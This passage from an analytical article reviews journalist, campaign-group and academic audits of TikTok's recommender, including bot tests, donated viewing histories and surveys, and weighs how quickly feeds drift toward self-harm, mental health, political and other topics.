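| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |

According to the report, vulnerable accounts got 12 times as many clips about self-harm and suicide as standard accounts. It argues that TikTok "identifies the user's vulnerability and capitalizes on it". But the vulnerable accounts' usernames referred to weight, so if the recommender had been using them, those accounts should have got more clips about weight. They got about a fifth as many body image clips as the standard ones, and only slightly more about eating disorders. The increase was almost entirely in clips about mental health, self-harm and suicide, which the usernames didn't mention.

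Chance could explain much of this. A vulnerable account might happen to get a few clips about depression early on. The researcher would like them, the recommender would show more, and the researcher would like those too. With only four accounts in each group, one or two such runs could produce a large gap. To find out whether usernames matter, the group would need many more accounts of each kind.

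The test gives better evidence of drift. On the vulnerable accounts, mental health clips rose from 6% of the feed in the first ten minutes to 27% in the last ten. The researchers followed the same rule throughout, so a change in their behaviour can't explain the rise.

### Half a feed, in minutes or in hours

In a larger test, Amnesty International (2023) and its technical partners, the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and AI Forensics, ran more than 30 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours on TikTok, almost half of the clips shown to accounts that had shown an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as accounts with no such interest got.

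The comparison with uninterested accounts makes this stronger evidence than *Deadly by Design*, in which all eight accounts liked the same kinds of clip. If almost half is ten times the uninterested accounts' share, that share is about 5%.

Amnesty International also ran three accounts by hand, one each in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. Researchers rewatched the mental health clips that TikTok suggested to these accounts. Between 3 and 20 minutes in, more than half of the clips in the feed were about mental health struggles. Within an hour, TikTok had recommended several that romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide.

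Both parts of the project found that about half the feed changed, one within 20 minutes and the other, which used automated accounts, after at least five hours. The automated accounts' feeds may have changed that much well before the researchers measured them. Even so, the gap suggests that no single figure describes how fast TikTok learns, because the speed depends on how strongly and consistently an account responds.

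Amnesty International also interviewed young people. Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, said that a video only had to catch his attention, "even if you don't like it", for more like it to appear. Francis, an 18-year-old in the Philippines, said that one sad video he could relate to made his whole feed sad, and that this affected how he felt. These interviews offer evidence about vulnerability and harm that a bot's feed can't, but a few interviews are weak evidence about young people in general.

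### Searches, and accounts posing as boys

Journalists have repeated these tests recently with fewer accounts. *Un día en el TikTok de un adolescente de 13 años* (2026), from the Spanish newspaper El País, describes a day on TikTok using accounts for two invented minors, Mario and Laura, aged 13 and 15. Within minutes, after a few interactions and searches, TikTok showed the accounts clips that made light of suicide and normalised self-harm. El País had six mental health experts assess the clips, which is unusual among these tests.

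Connor Hand of the British radio station LBC also ran two accounts, each posing as a 13-year-old. Hand reports in *Self-harm, eating disorders, golly dolls and Bernard Manning* that the account posing as a girl made a single search meant to suggest an interest in diet and fitness, and within minutes its feed was full of clips glorifying eating disorders. The account posing as a boy made no searches and still got sexual clips plainly unsuitable for a 13-year-old. TikTok told LBC that it removes 99% of harmful content before anyone reports it, and that it was reviewing the clips.

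A search is a deliberate request, so these tests provide little evidence of what a recommender infers from watch time. They may better reflect how a worried teenager behaves, though, since people search for things that trouble them.

Most early tests looked at sadness and weight loss, often using accounts that posed as girls. Researchers at Dublin City University instead posed as teenage boys, on both YouTube and TikTok. Jauns.lv's *Salauz sev žokli, citādi neizskatīsies labi!*, a Latvian news article, reports that their accounts immediately began getting clips that glorified male supremacy and expressed contempt for women. The article doesn't give exact timings or say what share of the clips were like this, but the fact that this happened on YouTube too fits Narayanan's view that TikTok's recommender is standard.

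### The Looks Trap

In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *The Looks Trap*, a test about looksmaxxing, an online trend that promotes extreme ways of improving one's appearance. Researchers set up six accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, simulated an interest in exercise, looks and looksmaxxing, and examined 6,781 recommended posts, according to Zakon.kz's *Алгоритмы TikTok подвергли критике после эксперимента с подростковыми аккаунтами*, a Kazakh news item based on a report in WIRED.

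The Center for Countering Digital Harm says on the campaign page for its report, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, that TikTok showed one account harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another suicide and self-harm content within five. The researchers judged that by the second hour, one post in four broke TikTok's rules.

The accounts got 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm in the second hour as in the first, according to Zakon.kz. But the campaign page says that the increase came after the researchers had "simulated worsening body anxiety". It therefore seems to have followed a change in the accounts' behaviour, whereas Zakon.kz's report makes it sound as if the feed grew darker by itself.

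The 19-fold rise doesn't show whether the recommender darkened the feed while the viewer behaved the same way, or responded to the viewer starting to linger on darker clips. Even if it was responding, it may have gone much further than the viewer did. The researchers could have separated these causes by copying each account after the first hour, as Kaplan and colleagues did in their audit, then simulating anxiety on one copy and carrying on as before with the other.

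A ratio also doesn't show the starting number. Two clips in the first hour and 38 in the second would be a 19-fold rise, and so would 20 and 380, but a child would see ten times as many of these clips with the larger numbers.

The finding still matters. Teenagers' worries do get worse, and a feed that responds by showing them far more about self-harm is alarming whether or not it made those worries worse.

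### Comparing the tests

| Test | Accounts | Signals used | First harmful clip | Share of feed | Who labelled the clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Journal's sadness bot, 2021 | 1 of over 100 | Lingering, rewatching | Sad clip in under 3 minutes | 93% on sadness or depression, after 36 minutes | The Journal, with software |
| The Journal's teenage accounts, 2021 | 31 | Mostly lingering | – | One theme dominated about 12 feeds | The Journal, with software |
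| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2022 | 8 | 10-second views and likes; weight-loss usernames on 4 | Suicide, 2.6 minutes; eating disorders, 8 minutes | Mental health rose from 6% to 27% on 4 accounts | Its own researchers |
| Amnesty International, 2023, automated | Over 30 | Watching mental health clips | – | Almost half after 5–6 hours | Amnesty and its partners |
| Amnesty International, 2023, by hand | 3 | Rewatching | – | Over half between 3 and 20 minutes | Amnesty and its partners |
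| El País, 2026 | 2 | A few interactions and searches | Within minutes | – | Six mental health experts |
| Hand, for LBC | 2 | Watching; one search on one account | Within minutes of the search | – | LBC |
| Center for Countering Digital Harm, 2026 | 6 | Simulated interest in looks, then body anxiety | Self-harm, 5 minutes; looksmaxxing, 8 minutes | One in four broke TikTok's rules, second hour | Its own researchers |

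The time to the first harmful clip is the least informative column, though it gets the headlines. The reported time usually comes from the fastest account, and a harmful clip can appear without the recommender having learned anything. Amnesty International's figures imply that one clip in twenty on an ordinary feed is about mental health and potentially harmful. A new account that skims through twenty clips would then have a 64% chance of seeing at least one, even without personalisation. Clips specifically about suicide are presumably rarer, but an early one may still reflect TikTok's moderation more than personalisation.

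The share of the feed, and how it changes, is better evidence about the recommender, but it depends heavily on how the clips are labelled. Most of the testers labelled the clips themselves, and the campaign groups were also arguing for new laws. *The Looks Trap*'s campaign page includes an appeal for readers to send the findings to Congress. The labels may still be right, but a clip about recovering from depression could count as depressive in one test and neutral in another. The shares would be much easier to compare if an independent panel labelled the clips without knowing which account had received them.

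### Are bots anything like people?

In 2021, a TikTok spokeswoman told the Journal that the bots' behaviour "in no way represents the behavior and viewing experience of a real person", partly because people have diverse and changing interests. A company representative made a similar objection in 2026, saying that *The Looks Trap* didn't reflect how teenagers behave in the app, according to Zakon.kz.

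The objection is partly right. A bot lingers on every clip that matches and skips everything else, whereas Zannettou and colleagues' data donors left more than half of their clips early. Bots also don't get bored, stop to eat or press "Not Interested". Few real viewers would have tolerated the 150 cartoons, for example. Bots therefore give the recommender clearer evidence than a person would, and the times in the table are probably shorter than most people's would be.

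But the recommender responds to recorded behaviour, whether a person or a bot produced it. If the student had spent 36 minutes watching every sad clip to the end and skipping the rest, he would have given TikTok much the same evidence as kentucky_96 did. Someone in a very low mood may watch more like this than a contented viewer would, and those are the users people worry about. TikTok partly accepted the point; its spokeswoman added that the company was reviewing how to stop "even highly unusual viewing habits from creating negative cycles". *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*, the Online Journalism Awards entry for the Journal's series, notes that TikTok challenged the method but also said it had adjusted the ways people can control the algorithm.

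The tests show that an ordinary feed can turn into a depressive one in less than an hour, but they don't measure how many people this happens to. Suppose an app has 10 million teenage users, and any of them who watched like a bot would end up with a depressive feed. If one in 1,000 watches that way, 10,000 teenagers have such a feed, and if one in 20 does, 500,000 have one. The bots' results would be the same in both cases. Only records from real users can distinguish them, such as the histories of nearly 900 Americans that, according to FlowingData, the Washington Post analysed.

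Psychologist Luis Fernando López-Martínez told El País that such content doesn't automatically change a teenager's behaviour but makes harm more likely in those who are already vulnerable. This is an expert's judgement, which a test with invented minors can't check.

TikTok is in a better position than journalists and campaigners to compare feeds on real people. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reported in August that US senators were questioning the company about an experiment that withheld a safety feature of its algorithm. A teenager who died by suicide was reportedly part of the test. If TikTok gave the feature to some users and withheld it from similar users, it has the data for such a comparison.

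## Do the findings hold up in controlled academic audits?

Most of the bots run by journalists and campaigners had no control accounts for comparison. A feed can change for reasons unrelated to its viewer, such as an app-wide dance craze or the recommender testing clips on new users. Academic auditors try to rule out such causes by running accounts in pairs.

### An account and its control

The researchers create two new accounts with the same country and language and run them at the same time. The personalised account behaves exactly like the control account except for one extra thing, such as watching every cat clip twice. If the two feeds diverge, the extra behaviour is the likely cause.

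Even two accounts that behave identically get somewhat different clips, so researchers also run control accounts side by side to measure how much their feeds differ by chance. They count only a larger difference as an effect.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran such pairs in January and February 2025. Researchers often treat falling play counts as a sign of personalisation, because a feed fitted to one person should contain more clips that few others watch. Play counts fell for the Wall Street Journal's bots. They also fell for the accounts in this audit that spent longer on clips matching a fixed list of interests, whose last 125 clips had 70% fewer plays on average than their first 125. But the fall was 64% for the controls, which gave every clip the same attention. Without controls, the researchers could easily have attributed the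 whole 70% to the accounts' interests.

### The early estimates

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, used pairs of bots to test which signals change a feed most. Following a creator had the most influence, and watching a clip for longer had about as much influence as liking it.

Vombatkere and colleagues asked how much of a feed is personalised, using the histories of the 220 data donors who had at least 1,000 clips on record. They checked each person's first 1,000 clips in order for links to what came before. A clip counted as exploitation if it had the same creator as any of the previous 50 clips, or if it shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the person had liked or watched to the end. Links to saved clips and followed creators also counted, however old they were.

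Two clips can share a hashtag by coincidence, so the researchers measured how often that happens. They took the clips that all the users had seen at a given position, say the 300th, and shuffled them among the users. Each shuffled history consisted of clips meant for other people, yet the rule still labelled about 20% of those clips as exploitation, compared with a little over half in the real histories. Allowing for these coincidences, the researchers estimated that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of a user's first 1,000 clips.

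A rough calculation puts the figure inside that range. If 37.5% of clips are personalised, and the rule also labels a fifth of the other 62.5% by coincidence, it will label 50% in total.

Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the quarter of users with the most exploitation to the quarter with the least. The most personalised users liked 14% of the clips they saw, against 3% for the least personalised, and 30% of their clips came from creators they followed, against 2%. Watch time differed less between the groups, at 93% of a clip's length against 84%. The researchers took these results as confirmation of Boeker and Urman's ranking of the signals. But their rule uses likes and follows to detect exploitation, so a person who likes many clips gives it more chances to find a link, which explains some of the agreement.

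### Repeating the tests in 2025

Mosnar and colleagues needed about nine person-months to repeat both studies. The published code for Boeker and Urman's bots lacked essential parts, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. Some of the original bots had simulated an interest in a sports event from the year they ran, which would hardly have come up in 2025. TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the website's code changed several times during the audit.

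The researchers therefore wrote new bots. In each scenario, a personalised account and its control each scrolled through 250 clips on TikTok's website in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The researchers compared feeds by the hashtags their clips shared. If two clips have ten different hashtags between them and share two, they are 20% similar. The similarity of two feeds is the average over every pair of clips, one from each feed.

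In Mosnar and colleagues' audit, the feeds of control accounts that behaved identically were only about 11% similar on average, with individual pairs ranging from 2% to 28%. Boeker and Urman found 35%. Mosnar and colleagues think TikTok may now explore more. Larger differences between the feeds of identical accounts also make any real effect harder to detect, and they ran most scenarios with only one pair of accounts.

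To compare the signals, the researchers used a looser measure that counts two clips as similar if they share a hashtag or if one hashtag contains another, as "cutecat" contains "cat". When the account watched random clips for longer, its personalised feed became 2.06% less similar to the control's between the first 125 clips and the last 125. When it watched clips that matched its interests for longer, the fall was 1.35%. Liking and following produced no such fall. The researchers concluded that watching is now the strongest signal, which reverses the earlier ranking.

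These differences are very small. Oddly, watching random clips had the larger effect, even though it gives a recommender no consistent taste to learn.

The comparison also has a problem. After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data under European data protection law. The watch histories almost exactly matched what the bots had done, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

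If those likes never reached the recommender, an account that liked clips sent it the same signals as its control. In the scenario with random likes, the personalised feed became 9.06% more similar to the control's. That change would then be due to chance, yet it is over four times as large as the effect the researchers credit to watching. Watching may have come out as the strongest signal partly because it was the only one that TikTok's website reliably recorded.

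The results also depended heavily on the measure. Accounts that watched random clips for longer looked less personalised than their controls when judged by play counts, which fell by 2% for those accounts and 38% for the controls. When the researchers tested location, controls in the United States were around ten times as similar to one another as to most accounts elsewhere under the strict hashtag measure. Under the looser measure, similarity was 80% to 90% among the controls and around 65% between them and most accounts elsewhere.

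TikTok also banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, mostly ones that only watched. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up on the audit there. The researchers suspect that TikTok detected some of the bots because of faulty proxy servers, which were meant to make the bots appear to be in a particular country.

Mosnar and colleagues' result on watch time is somewhat firmer, because TikTok did record how long the bots watched. Watching a matching clip for less than its full length made little difference to how many matching clips followed. Two full plays had a slightly larger effect, and four had a strong one. The earlier studies had found almost no gain from watching beyond 75% of a clip. TikTok may have changed since then, but Mosnar and colleagues also point to a flaw in the earlier work, where some bots watched the clips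 they were supposed to like for a smaller share of their length than other clips.

### Faster learning from clearer signals

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, found much larger effects. In the summer of 2024, they ran 42 bots that simulated an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model used each clip's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the bot's assigned interests. If it matched, the bot liked it, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the bot skipped the clip after 5% to 10% of its length. Each bot ran for about a week and saw around 3,000 clips.

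The researchers used a statistical method that detects changes in a series' average to find when matching clips became much more common. On average, the change came after 66 clips for the gaming bots, 140 for the food bots and 93 for bots with both interests. Most of the bots reached it within 200 clips, which Baumann and colleagues equate to about an hour and a half of browsing. At that pace, the gaming bots took half an hour and the food bots about an hour, in line with the times the Journal reported.

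Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' clips were about gaming and 52% of the food bots' clips about food. The researchers had planned to compare these figures with bots that had no interests, but TikTok removed those accounts, so they used each group as a control for the other. They counted how many gaming clips the food bots got and how many food clips the gaming bots got. Each group received far more clips on its own topic than the other group did.

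These findings may be compatible with the tiny differences Mosnar and colleagues found, because the two sets of bots gave such different signals. Mosnar and colleagues' bots were interested in films, food, gaming, pets, comedy and relationships, with hashtags as vague as "fun" and "love", and in most scenarios they also watched everything else to the end, so a recommender would have learned little from them. Baumann and colleagues' bots, which liked one or two things and skipped the rest, behaved more like the consistent viewer for whom a few clips are enough. They too used a web browser, so TikTok may not have recorded their likes and follows either. If so, it learned their interests mostly from what they rewatched and skipped.

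The bots' feeds narrowed only up to a point. For gaming bots, the topic of one clip had almost no effect on the topic of the next. The chance of a gaming clip was 68% after another gaming clip and 67% after a clip about something else. The recommender seems to have settled on a steady mix, with about a third of the feed on other topics. Bots with two interests, gaming and food, responded to both in the same way but were shown 49% gaming clips and only 18% food clips.

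### What a child sees without asking

A platform could also show children harmful clips without any personalisation. Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, tested this on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels using accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18. Some accounts scrolled through 300 clips, spending about 20 seconds on each, without liking or rewatching any. Others also ran a few searches. Because the accounts treated all clips alike, the audit mainly measures what each platform shows a new user of a given age.

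The researchers judged that 7.83% to 15% of the clips shown to accounts for 13-year-olds were harmful, compared with 4.67% to 8.33% for 18-year-olds. When the accounts for 13-year-olds only scrolled, YouTube showed them a harmful clip after about three minutes and TikTok after about four. However, most of the harm was rated low severity, a grade that included stand-up comedy with jokes about political revolutions. The YouTube accounts for 13-year-olds also had the least restrictive parental settings available.

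Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, found almost no difference by age in the share of harmful clips shown. In Italy, they ran ten accounts with a stated age of 13 and ten with a stated age just over 18, each scrolling through 88 clips a day for four days. In the typical account, about 2% of clips were harmful for the younger group and 3% for the older. These results are preliminary, and the labels are poor. The language model that sorted the clips worked only from their descriptions, and when three people checked a sample, they judged only 59% of the clips it had flagged to be harmful.

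Still, because this audit used ten accounts per age, it can show how much accounts of the same age differ, which Eltaher and colleagues' audit could not. The model flagged about 14% and 25% of clips in two of the younger accounts, several times the typical figure, though these two had behaved like the other eight. Eltaher and colleagues had only a few accounts for each age and platform, so one such account could produce most of the gap they found. On YouTube, 15% of clips were harmful for their 13-year-old accounts that only scrolled and 8% for those that also searched, a difference as large as the one between 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds. Either the searches or chance may have caused this difference.

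Neither audit suggests that a new account's feed is mostly harmful, whatever the user's age. In the campaigners' tests, feeds filled with clips about self-harm or depression after the accounts had reacted to such clips.

### Politics, vaccines and the flat earth

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, studied drift, by which they mean a gradual change in the share of a feed given to clips of a certain kind. They separated three forms of it:

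- Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of clips on any of the account's interests.
- Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between a divisive topic and a neutral one, when the account is interested in both.
- Polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of a divisive topic.

The divisive topics were US politics, vaccination, climate change and the belief that the earth is flat, and the neutral one was cooking. Most accounts also took a side. Before using the For You feed, each account searched for clips that fit its topic and any side it took, and watched, liked and saved at least 25. It then spent up to an hour a day on the feed, usually for 15 days, watching matching clips in full and skipping the rest after a second or two. A language model labelled the clips by topic and stance from their descriptions and speech, agreeing with human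 labels at least 95% of the time on topic and at least 90% on stance.

Thirty-two of the 68 accounts started with two interests, cooking and a divisive topic. About 70% of their clips soon matched one of these interests, but nearly all of the matching clips were about cooking.

Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, started with only a divisive topic but also watched any cooking clips that turned up. They received 5,117 clips on US politics, 735 on the flat earth, 126 on vaccines and six on climate change. The political accounts' feeds filled with politics within days and stayed that way. In the other feeds, cooking gradually took over, even though nobody had searched for it.

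Popularity probably doesn't explain this by itself, since the leading hashtags on vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may suppress topics associated with misinformation. A feed that quickly follows one interest may barely respond to another, so the figures for gaming may not hold for depression.

The political feeds showed no drift in stance. Accounts that started on the left or the right mostly kept getting clips from their own side, in steady proportions. The other four accounts watched clips from both sides equally, but roughly 85% of the political clips in their feeds were left-leaning at the start and about 90% by the end of their nine days. Pecher and colleagues say that events in the United States at the time could have caused this small shift.

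A larger political audit found a tilt the other way, towards Republican content. The 2026 study, published in *Nature* by researchers at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, used more than 300 bots with locations set to New York, Texas and Georgia, which saw more than 280,000 clips over 27 weeks. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, bots steered towards Republican content got 11.5% more clips matching their assigned party than Democratic bots did. Democratic bots were also much more likely than Republican ones to see the other party's content.

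TikTok objected, as it had to the Journal, that fake accounts do not reflect how real people use the app. It added that users see a much wider range of content and have many tools to control their feeds. But both groups of bots were artificial, so that alone doesn't explain why TikTok treated them differently. If Republican creators post more, or hold viewers' attention longer, a recommender with no partisan bias could produce the same result.

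The two audits could both be right because they tested different kinds of accounts. The Abu Dhabi bots each favoured one party, while Pecher and colleagues' four accounts favoured neither. Mosnar and colleagues' experience also gives reason to doubt that a political tilt found in one year will last into the next.

### How much of a feed follows the viewer

| Audit | Behaviour | Share of clips that matched an interest |
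|---|---|---|
| Vombatkere and colleagues | 220 real users | 30–50% of the first 1,000 |
| Mosnar and colleagues | Bots with broad interests that usually finished other clips too | About 36% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Bots that rewatched matching clips and skipped the rest | 52% for food, 67% for gaming |
| Pecher and colleagues, cooking and a divisive topic | Bots that searched first, then watched, liked and saved | About 70%, nearly all cooking |
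| Pecher and colleagues, US politics | The same, without searches for cooking | 60–80% |

The figures rise as the accounts' behaviour becomes more consistent, as one would expect if the recommender is learning from it. But they aren't strictly comparable. Mosnar and colleagues' 36%, for example, includes clips that would have matched anyway, since TikTok has plenty of clips tagged "food" or "love".

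The audits agree that TikTok increases a topic's share of the feed when an account responds to it consistently, and that this can happen within an hour or two. They also agree that some of the feed still covers other topics, though often only 10% to 20% of it for the political accounts. For the Journal's sadness bot, that share was just 7%, but none of these audits repeated that test with a control. Their findings differ on which signal matters most, whether children's accounts fare worse, and which political side benefits.

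### More of a topic, or more extreme?

Suppose a teenager sees 400 clips a day, 40 of them about fitness, and one in 20 fitness clips promotes dangerous dieting, so each day she sees two clips that promote it. That number will rise to 12 if the feed shows her 240 fitness clips and the share promoting dangerous dieting stays the same, or if it still shows her 40 fitness clips but raises that share to six in 20.

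She sees the same number of dangerous clips that day either way, but in one case the recommender has shown her more clips on a topic, and in the other it has shown her a more extreme version of it. A limit on fitness clips would solve only the first problem. When campaigners report that clips about self-harm multiplied in a feed, the figure alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Most of the audits can't detect a change in intensity either, because they sort clips by topic. Pecher and colleagues' stance labels come closer, but they don't measure intensity. A calm conservative commentator and a furious one both count as right-leaning, so a feed could swap one for the other without its measured stance changing. Eltaher and colleagues did grade severity, but their accounts gave the recommender no preferences to act on.

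Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, come closest to testing the distinction. They designed a program that learns by trial and error which actions steer a feed. It scores each clip from 0 to 1 on how well it fits a chosen topic and on how negative it is. If the goal is the most negative content on that topic, the target is (1, 1), and after each action the program earns a reward that depends on how close the next clip comes to the target:

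reward = 1 − (distance to the target ÷ √2)

√2 is the largest possible distance, so rewards run from 0 to 1. A cheerful clip on another subject, at (0.1, 0.1), earns 0.1, while a gloomy one close to the topic, at (0.9, 0.8), earns about 0.84. Over thousands of clips, the program would learn which action brings the best results: watching, liking, saving, reposting or skipping.

This learning was too slow on TikTok, where a thousand clips would take at least eight hours, and the app's bot detection interfered. Le and colleagues therefore replaced the learning with a fixed rule of liking a clip if it scored high enough and skipping it otherwise. Once an account had liked four of its last ten clips, it went through 50 more without reacting. The tests ran in the Android app, so they should have avoided the missing likes that Mosnar and colleagues encountered.

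After about 100 clips, an account that liked pet clips had seen three times as many of them as a control that only scrolled, and one that liked sports clips had seen twice as many. But an account that liked sad clips on any subject got no more sad clips than the control. Accounts that liked sad clips on one topic, such as mental health, cats or the weather, got 1.5 to 2 times as many of those as the control.

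Le and colleagues infer that TikTok's recommender prioritizes topic over mood. That would fit a system that places clips near each other when the same people watch them. Someone who watches sad clips about a lost dog and a flood may have little in common with other viewers of either, while people who watch clips about depression probably watch many of the same ones. Their inference also suggests that the Journal's bot got its 93% because depression is a topic on TikTok, with its own creators and hashtags.

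The evidence is limited, since Le and colleagues ran one account per experiment and their software judged mood correctly only 78% of the time. Their results do show that an account can push its feed towards the sadder clips on a topic by liking only those, but not that the recommender favours sadder clips by itself. To show that, an account that treated mild and extreme clips on a topic alike would still have to get a more extreme mix than the control. None of these audits ran that test for intensity. Pecher and colleagues ran it for political stance, with the four accounts that watched both sides, and found only the small shift to the left.

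So controlled audits have mainly measured drift towards more of a topic. That can still be dangerous, as with the teenager's 12 clips. In Baumann and colleagues' audit, clips also had fewer likes as the feeds filled with the bots' interests. The narrower feeds therefore probably held more of the unpopular clips that the Journal reported moderators largely leave unchecked.

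## Do real people's feeds behave the same way, and can they be turned back?

Bots can't show how often a real viewer's feed fills with one distressing topic. Donated viewing histories are better evidence on that.

### How people watch

Because donated files give only each clip's start time, Zannettou and colleagues worked out watch time from the gaps. If one clip starts at 22:00:00 and the next at 22:00:32, the viewer spent about 32 seconds on the first. A gap of three hours means the person put the phone down. The researchers used a statistical method to separate viewing from breaks and chose a cut-off of 105 seconds.

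The 347 donors left 24% of clips within the first fifth and watched 45% to the end. They left the other 31% partway between those points, which makes it hard to tell whether they liked the clip. Most bots produce few of these ambiguous views.

Donors used TikTok more as time went on. On the first day in their records, they watched an average of 107 clips over about 29 minutes. After 80 days of use, they averaged more than 200 clips a day, and after 120 days they averaged more than 50 minutes a day. Use also rose among the 26% of donors with a full 120 days on record.

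Viewers kept finishing about 45% of clips, although the share they liked rose by half or more. If the recommender had been getting steadily better at guessing what would hold each person, the share they finished should have risen too. Viewers may become choosier as their feeds improve, which would hide the improvement. Zannettou and colleagues also suggest that TikTok might deliberately mix in clips that people will skip, since a mix of wins and losses can keep gamblers playing. They didn't test this, and ordinary exploration would produce the same mix of clips.

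Choosing whom to follow influenced the feed less than donors might have expected. Over the 120 days, the average number of accounts a donor followed grew from 40 to 350, yet clips from followed accounts stayed at about 10% of what donors watched. Donors were slightly less likely to finish those clips than clips from accounts they didn't follow, so a recommender that learns mainly from watching would be unlikely to show more of them.

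The data has several gaps. The researchers advertised to American adults and paid up to $20 in gift cards, but 52% of the people who responded lived in Africa. Everyone was still using TikTok, so the sample leaves out people who had quit because their feeds bored or upset them. The researchers couldn't get details of about 17% of the clips, because they had been deleted or belonged to private accounts. TikTok deletes clips that break its rules, so anyone who uses donated histories to look for harmful clips will probably undercount the worst ones.

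Zannettou and colleagues did not sort clips by topic. Their data show that people kept watching more, but not whether anyone's feed narrowed.

### Why some topics are harder to clear

In December 2025, the Washington Post published an analysis that did sort clips by topic. Nearly 900 American users had sent the newspaper their histories, which contained 14.8 million clips, an average of more than 16,000 per user. The Post's journalists assigned topics using keywords in each clip's transcript and on-screen text.

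The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the article, *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?*, explains how the Post measured a topic's persistence. For each mental health clip in a person's history, the journalists counted the mental health clips among the 50 before it and the 50 after it, and took the difference. They then averaged these differences separately for clips that people watched at least 90% of and clips that people skipped.

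The Post reported that it took 2.2 skips to undo one view of a mental health clip, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics. To see how such a figure is calculated, suppose that a watched mental health clip is followed by an average of 0.44 more such clips in the next 50, and a skipped one by 0.20 fewer (both numbers are invented). Undoing one view would then take 0.44 ÷ 0.20, or 2.2 skips.

The difference matters because most people watch some clips on a topic and skip others. Suppose the effects simply add up, and a viewer watches 40% of the clips on every topic. Out of every ten mental health clips, the four he watches add as much as 8.8 skips would remove. He skips only six, so the topic grows. Out of every ten cat clips, the four he watches add as much as 5.2 skips would remove, so his six skips make the topic gradually disappear. At these ratios, mental health clips keep increasing for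 anyone who watches more than about 31% of them, while the threshold for cat clips is about 43%.

Amy Russell, a 35-year-old who sent the Post her history, described almost exactly this. Clips about ADHD had led her to a diagnosis that she says changed her life for the better, but later she couldn't get rid of the clips, even by scrolling past them. About one in 11 clips in her feed was about mental health. She said the cat videos she wanted "disappear really quickly".

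The Post's method can't show that watching a clip caused the increase after it. Someone who watches one clip about anxiety to the end may be having a bad evening and watch the next three as well. The 50 clips that follow then reflect all four views, but the method counts the whole rise toward each of them. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on a related project, suggests that mental health may be a topic people want only sometimes. If so, they watch it in bursts, which could make the topic look more persistent than it is. Researchers could test whether watching causes the increase by copying a bot account and having one copy watch a clip while the other skips it.

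There are other reasons for caution. People who volunteer their histories to a newspaper may be unusually worried about their feeds. The Post also averaged over clips, so a person who saw 2,000 mental health clips counted as much as 200 people who saw ten each. And "mental health" included cheerful clips about living with ADHD, so the 2.2 figure doesn't measure despair. A TikTok spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works".

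Still, the comparison between topics is harder to dismiss than any single figure, because the same people provided the data on cats and on mental health. A general trait of the volunteers, such as heavy use, would affect both. Something about mental health clips, or about how people watch them, makes the clips stay in feeds longer.

Nobody outside TikTok knows why. Stevie Chancellor, who studies AI and its risks at the University of Minnesota, told the Post that people who see many such clips may spend longer in the app or be more likely to spend money later, and that the effect may be entirely unintended. The journalists also found that watching clips about romantic relationships made mental health clips more likely to appear. The Journal's sadness bot had also moved from breakup clips to depression clips.

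### Pupils who hadn't gone looking

Histories from adults reveal little about children. Researchers at the University of Oxford instead used answers from 32,102 pupils aged 11 to 18 in a 2025 survey of schools in England. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* that about one in three had seen self-harm content online in the past month, and that most of those who had seen it had never looked for it.

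The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that 34.5% of the pupils had seen self-harm content in the past month. Of those, 72.9% had only come across it without looking for it, which is about a quarter of all the pupils. HuffPost Greece reports that 66.2% of those who had seen such content said a platform had recommended it.

A pupil who never searched for self-harm content may still have led a recommender to show it. Lingering on even one sad clip gives the recommender a signal, and the pupil may not remember doing it. We therefore can't tell from the pupils' answers whether the recommender learned something about them or shows such clips to everyone. The answers do show that banning searches for self-harm would not prevent most of the exposure.

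Holly Bear, who led the study, pointed out that the term also covers supportive posts, such as a person's account of recovering. The pupils were describing everything they saw online, including on apps without short videos. UA.News' *63% of teens who sought AI support wanted additional help*, which covers another study based on the same survey, notes that the pupils came mainly from Oxfordshire and Liverpool and that the researchers had not chosen the schools at random.

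Pupils who had seen self-harm content, by any route, reported more anxiety, depression and loneliness than those who hadn't. The survey can't show which came first.

### The safeguard that 15 million people didn't get

TikTok was trying to break up such feeds by late 2021. Its staff used the term "negative-affect filter bubbles" for repetitive runs of clips about depression, anxiety, loneliness, self-harm or suicide. They designed a change to the recommender to interrupt those runs and began releasing it to users in early 2022.

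TikTok withheld the change from about 10% of its American users, some 15 million people, according to a confidential company document that Bloomberg reported on in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*). This was part of a test, which ran for up to a year, to find out whether the safer feed made people use the app less.
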